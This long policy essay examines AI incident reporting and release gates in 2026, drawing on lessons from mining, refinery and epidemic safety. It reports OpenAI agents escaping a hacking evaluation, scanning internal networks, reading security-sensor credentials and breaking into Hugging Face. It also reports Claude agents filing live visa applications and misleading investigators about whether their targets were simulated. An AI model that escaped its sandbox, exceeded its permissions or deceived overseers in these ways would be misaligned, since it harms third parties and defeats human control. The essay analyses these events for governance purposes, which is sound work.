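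GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, reports that California officials said OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face fell below their reporting threshold. This is unsurprising, since nobody died and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. The provision on deceptive models comes closest to covering the breach, but it applies only outside evaluations, and the agents broke out during an evaluation. New York's law probably wouldn't have covered the breach either, had it been in force. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition of a reportable incident, so California's first yearly summary may leave out the most alarming failures of 2026.

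The EU's high-risk rules did not apply either, because OpenAI was testing general-purpose models for hacking ability rather than selling a system for a listed use. OpenAI notified the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but commentators disagree about whether it had to.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Both could be true partly because the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, so whether a company has to report an escape can depend on what the agents damage afterwards. If OpenAI's agents had escaped by the same route and only browsed the web, its controls would have failed just as badly, but there might have been no serious incident to report.

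Fischer and Presta doubt that even the actual breach qualified as a serious incident, because it arguably caused no death, injury or serious property damage, did not disrupt critical infrastructure and did not violate fundamental rights. The Commission has clarified that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but this guidance isn't binding. Privacy law doesn't cover most of the reported break-ins by agents either, because they exposed no personal data.

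In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents. Some coverage, including *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), called this an investigation. But on 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings had not yet opened and could begin that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

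Any case will have to address the Act's exemption for research, because the incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the companies might have failed to assess risks properly during internal research. That would be a different violation from failing to report an incident, so OpenAI's prompt notice would not necessarily be a defence. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but it gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, three weeks after the agents entered Hugging Face.

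### The federal guidance of October 2026

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. In early October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, then put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing a process (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). On 16 October, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI, including systems that companies already use.

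The agencies define a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise limits or security measures its operator set. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A *control near miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

These definitions cover problems at an earlier stage than the usual ones do. If an agent escapes from a test and does no damage, most people would call that a near miss, but under the guidance it is an incident. A near miss would be something like an agent finding an open route to the internet and not taking it.

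The agencies also separate control incidents, in which the AI system causes the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. Hoefer's example of a control incident is Claude's 20 visa applications, in which a model moved from a practice form to a live government website without anyone hacking anything. If an outsider hijacks an agent with a prompt injection, however, the agencies count its actions as instructed. People could disagree about whether smaller cases, such as Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, meet the requirement that an incident be "significant".

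Applied to events at OpenAI, the definitions give quite different results:

| Event | California's law | EU rule for general-purpose models | Federal guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late May: agents exchange messages and reach the internet | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Probably a control incident |
| 27 June: agents scan OpenAI's research network | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Probably a control incident |
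| 11–13 July: agents break into Hugging Face | Not reportable, according to state officials | Disputed, but OpenAI reported it | A control incident |

Shorter deadlines would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI disclosed the breach the day after it understood what had happened. A duty to report the earlier events could have helped. If a 72-hour deadline had run from the alert of 27 June, officials would have had a report by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face.

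Even the faster report might not have prevented anything. OpenAI's responders believed the test could safely continue and would presumably have told officials so. Someone in the receiving office would have needed the expertise to disagree. Kolt and colleagues wrote that such an office needs qualities including technical competence, information security, legal authority and independence, and called the combination a new "muscle" for governments to develop.

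Better evidence would make it easier to check a company's judgment. Hoefer reports that the agencies want companies to preserve evidence in logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report. Tampering is a real danger, since OpenAI's agents had been able to read credentials for the company's own security sensors.

In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that the agencies also warn against relying only on AI to monitor and restrain other AI. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, had told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI for this because their tests generate so much data. Companies will find this advice harder to follow than the advice on logs, but they could at least have people check the most serious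 alerts.

California could make the guidance binding. Under SB 53, its Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly equivalent to the state's own. A developer that then chooses to follow the federal standard violates state law if it falls short. It is uncertain whether the October guidance would qualify, and there is no sign that California has designated it.

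### Proposals to extend the duties

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, wants California, New York and the EU to learn more from each incident. Its brief makes seven recommendations, and most fit something that went wrong in 2026:

| Recommendation | A case it fits |
| --- | --- |
| Require reports of near misses | Staff at OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the breach |
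| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out during tests |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events | OpenAI let METR investigate, but the limited scope left questions open |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible |
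| Specify which data developers must preserve | Anthropic found a break-in from January only when it searched its records in August |
| Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly | OpenAI waited to finish its own inquiry before telling Australia |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out and share the lessons | OpenAI restarted its test on 7 July, and by the next day the agents were back online |

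Safe harbours may be the hardest of these to design. A candid report can record what engineers knew and when, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Strong protection would encourage companies to report, but it could also shield a company that had ignored repeated warnings.

GovAI's proposals mainly concern frontier developers. Matias and Zhang, of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, want reporting to extend beyond them, partly because the developer of an open-weight model can't see what other people do with it. In an October 2026 memo on New York's law, they object to deciding which models are covered by how much money and computing power went into training them. A smaller model that can spend money or control a computer may be more dangerous than a larger one that only answers questions. They would consider how independently a system acts,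 where people use it and which tools it has.

Matias and Zhang also doubt that reports will be reliable without common standards for describing and analysing incidents. They argue that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, can give it an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no dependable way to prevent this. Anthropic's experience partly supports this argument, because Claude's repeated statements that its targets were simulated misled the company at first. Matias and Zhang also suggest making reporting less burdensome, because New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid it, and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

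Their approach would bring the reporting of present-day and severe harms closer together. A company that built a health-care agent on someone else's model might report its failures through the same system as a frontier laboratory, and officials would get regular practice at handling reports. But by early 2026, developers had deployed and users had downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and an office that received a report on every fault could take weeks to reach a serious one. Ireland's privacy regulator already responds more slowly because of the number of complaints it receives. Governments that widened the duty to report would need a good way to sort reports by urgency.

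### Where the rules came from

If work on present-day harms builds capacity to handle severe risks, we would expect some of these rules to come from earlier reporting systems. The EU's rules are the clearest example. The reporting deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days for high-risk AI match those that medical device manufacturers already had to meet, and the categories of harm resemble those in product safety law. The EU then applied much the same definition of a serious incident to general-purpose models.

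In this case, the earlier system carried over, along with its limitations. A definition based on injury and damage works for a faulty heart monitor, because the manufacturer usually hears of a fault when it affects a patient. But if an agent escapes from a test, the most useful time to report it is before it has harmed anyone, so the definition works poorly there.

California's law, SB 53, has a different origin. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators wrote it to implement the recommendations of a working group on frontier models, which the governor had convened after vetoing a stricter bill on catastrophic harms. Its definition of an incident was largely new, though researchers had already been studying incident reporting elsewhere. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), for example, drew lessons from other reporting systems.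 But the databases of everyday AI harms don't seem to have shaped the law's threshold, which excludes nearly everything in them.

New York took its definition of a reportable incident largely from California, but it gave the job of handling reports to its Department of Financial Services, which already requires banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. The department's staff should therefore know how to handle an incomplete early notice, though they will need other expertise to judge whether a model is out of control.

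The federal guidance draws most heavily on cybersecurity. On 14 May, two months before the breach, NIST gathered more than 400 people to discuss AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that the agency plans to update its existing guide to cybersecurity incidents. Nine of the ten technical controls in the October guidance refer to existing NIST cybersecurity documents. The exception is the advice to give agents clear instructions about their task and its limits.

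This is good evidence that capacity built on frequent harms can be useful against more dangerous AI, but those harms were mostly ordinary hacking, not biased triage, privacy abuse or disinformation. Cybersecurity also had a better starting point for defining an incident, because US law counts an event that "imminently jeopardizes" a computer system as one, even before anyone has suffered a loss.

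## Deciding whether a model may be released

Incident reports reach officials after something has gone wrong. A release gate acts earlier, by keeping a model from users until it passes a check. Many procedures look like gates but cannot stop anything. A real gate has four parts:

- a measure: somebody measures a quantity that bears on the harm
- a threshold: somebody fixes the passing result before seeing the score
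- authority: a particular person or body can say no
- a consequence: a model that fails stays unreleased, or restricted, until someone fixes it

The British driving test has a measurement, a threshold, a decision-maker and a consequence. The examiner counts faults, a learner fails with one serious fault or more than 15 minor ones, the examiner decides the result, and a learner who fails may not drive alone. Without the consequence, the test would only record faults, and a learner who failed could still drive alone.

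### GPT-2 and GPT-4o

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but published only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

In a study by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output. But OpenAI had not announced a score at which it would withhold the model, so neither result could count as a failure. It also said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". By then two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own model of the same size.

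OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, still lists widening access in stages as a possible safeguard against malicious users. But it no longer tracks the original worry. The first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a possible source of catastrophe. The April 2025 version dropped it, and OpenAI now handles persuasion through its usage rules and its investigations of influence operations. To be tracked, a category now has to threaten thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the harm has to be immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria exclude most of the slow damage in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario.

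OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 by including harmful manipulation in *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a separate document that explains how the company meets Californian and European requirements. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists manipulation as a risk that developers must assess. OpenAI probably brought the subject back because of the law, rather than because of anything it had learned from GPT-2.

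The GPT-4o case had more lasting effects. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explained on 2 May that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and let the good results outweigh the concerns of the testers, who could not block the release.

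OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability and problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative. That August, the system card for GPT-5, the document describing the model's tests, gave flattery scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In October OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models.

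Flattery, a present-day harm, changed how OpenAI decides on releases. OpenAI still has not published a score at which flattery would stop a launch, and there is no public sign that it has ever stopped one. OpenAI's promise to act on experts' unease could be valuable for a dangerous model, since the numbers may look fine in that case too.

### Medical devices and hiring tools

In the United States, a company that wants to sell an AI system as a medical device generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes without a specialist reading the images. The researchers who ran its trial decided in advance that the system had to catch more than 85% of patients with that damage and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%. The FDA could have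 kept it off the market if it had fallen short, so this gate had all four parts.

Most AI devices take an easier route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older product then sets the threshold, and it may itself have passed by comparison with an even older one. The review is also weaker on bias than on accuracy. Of the 130 AI devices that Wu and colleagues examined in 2021, 126 had been through only retrospective studies, which use data already collected, and only 17 had public summaries that mentioned performance in demographic subgroups.

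Some health software reaches users without premarket review. In 2016 Congress exempted certain tools that support a clinician's decisions, as long as the clinician can check the basis for the advice. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health without FDA clearance and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, so outside researchers found its triage errors only after the public had access.

New York City's law on hiring tools requires a measure of bias but sets no threshold for it. Since July 2023, employers in the city may not use certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is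 0.6. Federal guidelines have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign since 1978, but under the city's law an employer that publishes a 0.6 can keep using the tool, although it might still be breaking other discrimination laws.

Few employers have published even that much. In a 2024 study, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, who found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give candidates. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some don't use such tools, and the law lets employers judge for themselves whether a tool meets its narrow definition, which makes violations very hard to prove.

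The state's comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The city relied mostly on complaints, which were unlikely to reveal many violations because candidates rejected by software seldom know enough to complain. It had received two complaints in two years, perhaps partly because its telephone service misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

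The audits may have given some firms practice in measuring bias, but the law is a poor guide for deciding whether to release an AI model that could pose severe risks. The FDA's review of IDx-DR is a much better guide, though it depended on doctors being able to establish which patients had the disease. Nobody has an equally good way to check whether a model would help someone start a pandemic.

### The companies' frameworks for severe risks

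For severe risks, the companies mostly run the gates themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve developers. Nine set capability thresholds, nine describe conditions for halting a release, and eight describe conditions for halting development. The three best-known policies compare as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
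| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measure | Tests of dangerous abilities, plus risk reports | Tests in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | Tests in five areas, including manipulation and misalignment |
| Threshold | Mostly described in words | "High" and "Critical" levels, described in words | "Critical Capability Levels", described in words |
| Authority | Company leadership | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision | An internal body, but it is unclear who could overrule executives |
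| Consequence | General promise to pause dropped in February 2026 | No release at High without sufficient safeguards; development halts at Critical until the company has specified safeguards | No general release until the internal body accepts a safety case |

Anthropic's original 2023 policy had the clearest consequence. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute critique by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, notes that Anthropic removed the financial promise first.

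On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The new policy separates recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic will do alone, and provides for risk reports and external review. An appendix sets out commitments related to competitors. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, most recently in July according to the public record. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes outsiders who consider the change a broken commitment, including some who concluded that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything.

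Anthropic's reasoning is defensible, because if one careful company stops and the others continue, the most dangerous model may come from one of the others. But competition is also when a release rule most needs to hold, and a company that pauses only when its rivals do lets them make part of its decision. OpenAI's framework has a similar but narrower exception. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

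At OpenAI, the people who decide whether to release a model also want it released. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate appoints its members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts grades AI companies, recommends removing the leadership's power to override the group. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

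### Astra at the threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached its framework's Critical level for hacking. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Under the framework, OpenAI should halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

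A partial halt followed. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the training pause after the July breach lasted two weeks and that many Astra workloads were still waiting for stricter security on 18 August, though smaller training runs continued. On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run it had held back. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It has since released the model.

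The delays are good evidence that the framework had consequences, since idle training runs are expensive and OpenAI described the cost as great. However, an accident prompted part of the pause, so the framework was not the only cause. OpenAI had also defined the Critical level 16 months earlier without defining what protection would be enough for a model that reached it. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August, as Axios reported in *Openai to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was therefore deciding what protection to require while the model was already awaiting approval.

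In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests written to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the results are hard to interpret because OpenAI did not state in its announcement what rate Astra had to reach. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires staff to choose an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so an internal figure may exist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how much assurance OpenAI would need.

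OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first. This resembles the staged release of GPT-2, but the idea could also have come from security researchers, who have long shared dangerous findings with a few trusted people first.

California's SB 53 now gives companies' own release rules some legal force. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But each company writes its own thresholds and can revise them, so the threat of a penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less.

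### Scores without a pass mark

System cards often report results for bias, and sometimes for privacy, but the major developers don't appear to publish a score on either that would block a release. In GPT-5's system card, OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning version did slightly worse than its predecessor on the part of a standard bias test where the text supplies the correct answer, but this led to no further action. In the same card, OpenAI treated the model as High capability in biology and applied additional safeguards. The lower bias score might have been harmless, but OpenAI had not set a score that would have required action.

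The safety frameworks don't fill the gap. Of the twelve policies METR compared, only Cohere's and NVIDIA's name discrimination among the risks they cover, and none lists privacy. This is partly because, as Ziosi and colleagues argued, a general model's abilities reveal little about whether it will violate someone's rights in a particular setting. A developer could still set limits for a few common uses, such as refusing to offer a model for medical triage if the model missed urgent cases five percentage points more often in one ethnic group than in another.

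Release gates are therefore more formal for the harms with the least data. If the teams working on present-day harms had built the gates for later risks, one would expect the opposite. Developers seem to have designed the severe-risk frameworks largely from scratch, with help from older safety industries.

### Gates that come too late

The July 2026 breach showed a more basic problem with reviewing models before public release. Even the strictest review would not have applied to the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

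The breach resulted from internal tests of a dangerous ability. OpenAI ran these tests partly to decide which safeguards its models would need before release.

One reply is to require checks earlier. OpenAI's framework already did this on paper. It covered significant agents used only inside the company, and it required protection against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for hacking. Either OpenAI did not count the tests as large-scale internal use or staff did not apply the rule, and the company doesn't seem to have explained which. The Future of Life Institute's panel, using evidence collected up to 3 June, had recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of broad internal use before that use began.

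OpenAI has since added conditions to earlier stages. It requires monitors on training and tests and, since 7 August, whenever Astra uses tools. It estimates that monitoring an activity adds roughly 20% to its computing cost. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out different protections for research, internal use and public release.

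A gate on training is harder to build than one on release. The developer has to decide before it knows what the model will be able to do, so it has less to measure. Nobody outside the company sees the decision unless a law requires it. Customers are not waiting for the result, so it is easier to make an exception quietly.

In the United States, researchers who want to test a medical device that could seriously harm patients need approval from the FDA and an ethics board before the trial starts. That review covers whether the test is safe to run, and a later one covers whether the device is good enough to sell. An equivalent for AI would have required somebody to confirm that the sandbox was sealed and the monitor was on before ExploitGym began. Review before testing is probably the most useful practice frontier developers could take from a system built for present-day harms. OpenAI appears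 to have adopted its version in response to the breach.

Another reply is that release still matters a great deal, even if a model can be dangerous earlier. Release gives millions of people the chance to misuse a model, and a developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Preparing products for release also produced several of the safeguards that OpenAI could have used in July. A release gate is therefore worth having, but developers also need an earlier one.

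### Do the same companies do well on both?

If handling present-day harms builds capacity for severe risks, companies that are good at one should tend to be good at the other. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, published grades for nine companies in July 2026:

| Company | Current harms | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B- | D+ |
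| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Z.ai | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F |
| Meta | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. To calculate it here, rank the companies from 1 to 9 in each column and give tied companies the average of the places they share. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, share second and third place on current harms, so each gets 2.5. If x and y are a company's two ranks, and 5 is the average rank, then

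ρ = Σ(x − 5)(y − 5) / √(Σ(x − 5)² × Σ(y − 5)²) = 41.25 / √(58 × 42) ≈ 0.84

That correlation is strong and unlikely to be due to chance. The same three companies lead both columns, which would happen only once in 84 times if the two orderings were unrelated.

It is still weak evidence for transfer. The sample is only nine companies, and six of them got an F for existential safety, so the result comes almost entirely from the gap between the three leaders and the rest. Those six companies' grades on current harms range from C- to F, with no matching difference in their existential safety grades. But F is the lowest possible grade, so it may hide real differences in existential safety.

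The same seven experts also graded both columns, so a reviewer who admires a company's openness or distrusts its leaders may mark it up or down on everything. The panel worked largely from public documents and a company survey, which favours firms that publish a lot. The evidence stops on 3 June, before the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic came to light, so two of the top three grades for existential safety do not reflect the clearest failures of the year.

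Even a perfect correlation would not show which way the influence ran. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have large safety teams and a lot of money, which could raise both grades without either kind of work helping the other. A better test would be whether companies that improved on current harms later improved on existential safety, but the index has existed only since 2024 and its list of companies has changed.

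## Whether preventing frequent harms prevented disasters in other fields

AI companies have too short a record to show whether handling small harms well makes large ones less likely. Mines, refineries, health services and airlines have longer records that include disasters. In these fields, work on frequent harms helped mainly when those harms had the same causes as the disaster, or when the same staff could respond to both. In at least one case, this work also made managers overconfident.

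### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked in the American insurance industry, published a ratio that became one of the best-known ideas in workplace safety. For every accident that caused a major injury, he counted 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. The numbers form a triangle when drawn in layers with the major injury on top. Later writers changed the layers. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* describes one version with 600 unsafe acts, 30 near misses and 10 minor injuries for each major one.

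Preventing minor injuries reduces deaths only if it removes causes that the two share. Many safety managers concluded that minor and major accidents have the same causes and occur in a roughly fixed ratio, so halving minor injuries would also halve deaths. But suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory has 1,000 minor injuries a year, of which 800 are cuts and strains and 200 come from falls that could have killed someone. Managers could prevent 500 of the cuts and strains with better gloves and lifting equipment and report a 50% improvement without saving any lives.

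A former global safety director at General Motors described a similar problem in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. In the late 1980s, he and his colleagues noticed that the hazards killing workers had nothing to do with sprains and strains. When they took this to senior management, belief in the triangle was "a huge barrier".

Heinrich's original data are lost, so nobody can check his ratio. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) is the best modern test. It used data from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. The table shows how much each additional incident multiplied the odds of a fatal year.

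| Incident in the previous year | Considered alone | Adjusted for hours worked and other incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Injury that needed more than first aid, with no lost workdays | 1.19 | 1.01 (could be chance) |
| Reportable incident without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Large mines have more of every kind of accident, which explains much of the middle column. After the adjustment, ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths, but disabling injuries and near misses still did. By these figures, a mine with ten more near misses than an otherwise similar one would have about 22% higher odds of a death the following year.

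These near misses were serious. Mines had to report events such as explosions, lasting fires and hoist failures even if nobody was hurt, and about three-quarters of the reports without injuries concerned falls of the roof or rock face, which could have killed a miner standing in the wrong place. Yorio and Moore found no fixed ratio, and they did not examine causes, so their results show which incidents are useful warnings but not that preventing them prevents deaths. A follow-up, *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), also found that lesser incidents could predict deaths, with significant caveats.

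An AI agent's escape from a test that harms nobody is much like a roof fall in an empty tunnel. A biased triage score is more like a strained back. It is worth preventing, but it is a poor predictor of whether an agent will escape. The mining data therefore support the proposals for near-miss reporting in AI, as long as the reports cover events that could have become disasters.

### The Texas City explosion

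On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

At the board's urging, BP set up and paid for an outside inquiry, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel. The panel distinguished personal safety, which covers accidents such as slips and falls, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials contained and under control. BP had greatly improved its personal safety, but according to the panel's report, quoted by the journalist Izundu, the company "mistakenly interpreted" its falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

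A falling injury rate could not have shown whether the risk of an explosion was high. A refinery might explode once in several decades, so in almost every year that risk doesn't affect the injury figures, however large it has become. Better handrails can lower the injury rate by reducing falls, but they don't fix explosion hazards such as a faulty gauge on a tower.

BP did have more relevant warnings and, as in the mines, they came from smaller failures that resembled the disaster. The same vent stack had released flammable vapour several times in the previous decade, and the refinery had two other fatal accidents in 2004. According to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*, consultants working for the panel found that BP had failed to learn from near misses at all five of its US refineries. They also found overdue equipment tests and corroding pipes that staff had ignored.

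The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called for new safety indicators and a better system for reporting incidents. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for counting leaks, activations of safety systems and overdue inspections separately from injuries. That April, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded while under contract to BP, and 11 people died. Managers were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work.

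An AI company could make BP's mistake by treating fewer user complaints, or better bias scores, as evidence that its internal tests are safe. It would learn more by measuring what share of internal agent activity is monitored, how often agents try to cross a boundary, and how long staff need to stop every running copy of a model. OpenAI took ten days to reach full containment in July 2026, which is a process-safety figure of this kind, though the company learned it from a real breach.

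### Nigeria's polio staff and Ebola

On 20 July 2014 a man with Ebola flew from Liberia to Lagos, a city of about 21 million people. Doctors at a private hospital first treated him for malaria, then suspected Ebola and isolated him. He had potentially exposed 72 people at the airport and the hospital (Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues, 2014, *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak*). The disease later spread to a second large city, Port Harcourt, but Nigeria stopped the outbreak at 20 cases and eight deaths.

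Nigeria had already opened a national emergency centre for polio in October 2012. *The Public Health Legacy of Polio Eradication in Africa* explains that government bodies, UN agencies and charities had been running parts of the polio programme in relative isolation, and that such centres brought them together under government leadership. Three days after the traveller landed, Nigeria opened a similar centre for Ebola. The government chose its manager for experience rather than rank, appointing Faisal Shuaib, the polio centre's deputy manager.

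Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola*, identify what carried over:

- People: the World Health Organization (WHO) brought in 25 polio workers from unaffected states, and most of the outbreak's disease trackers came from polio surveillance.
- Tools: health workers recorded their visits on mobile phones, a method based on the tracking of polio vaccination teams.
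- Skills: staff who had persuaded reluctant families to cooperate with polio work now had to persuade people exposed to Ebola to accept monitoring.

The trackers made about 18,500 in-person visits to follow 892 people who might have caught the disease, and they lost track of only one. In the simple model introduced earlier, the polio staff raised coverage and the chance that someone could act in time.

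The polio programme did not provide everything the Ebola response needed. Emergency money arrived slowly. The isolation ward opened late because too few Nigerian health workers were willing to care for Ebola patients, partly for lack of training. Inaccurate early news reports caused a scare, and some people drank large amounts of salt water, hoping to avoid infection.

The evidence that the polio programme made the difference is good but not independent. Shuaib led both the response and the first account of it, and most of Vaz's co-authors worked for WHO, which took part. Vaz and colleagues describe what happened without comparing Nigeria to a similar country that had no polio centre. Senegal also stopped Ebola after a single imported case that year. Nigeria had other advantages, including a laboratory in Lagos that could confirm the disease. Still, a new organisation probably could not have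 found and trained so many trackers in days. *The role of polio emergency operations centers* reports that Nigeria also used the polio centre's staff and facilities in other outbreaks between 2014 and 2019.

Misuse investigators at AI companies can move between threats in much the same way. Nigeria's experience is less encouraging for regulators, because its health ministry had authority over both diseases, while a privacy regulator has authority only over personal data.

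### Preparedness scores and COVID-19

Health workers control both polio and Ebola partly by finding and following people. The Global Health Security Index offers a test of the broader idea that general preparation helps against whatever disaster comes next. Published in October 2019, shortly before COVID-19 appeared, it scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, among other things. The United States ranked first with 83.5.

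In an early study, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found that neither score predicted how quickly countries detected their first COVID-19 case or how many people had died of the disease by July 2020. In some comparisons, countries rated as better prepared did worse.

Part of this was an illusion. Well-prepared countries tend to be rich and have older populations, which the virus hit hardest. They also counted infections and deaths more completely, according to *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*. The pattern also changed over time. *The Global Health Security Index: Another Look* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that among major EU countries and the UK, higher scores went with higher death rates early on (a correlation of 0.52) but lower ones by July 2021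 (−0.55).

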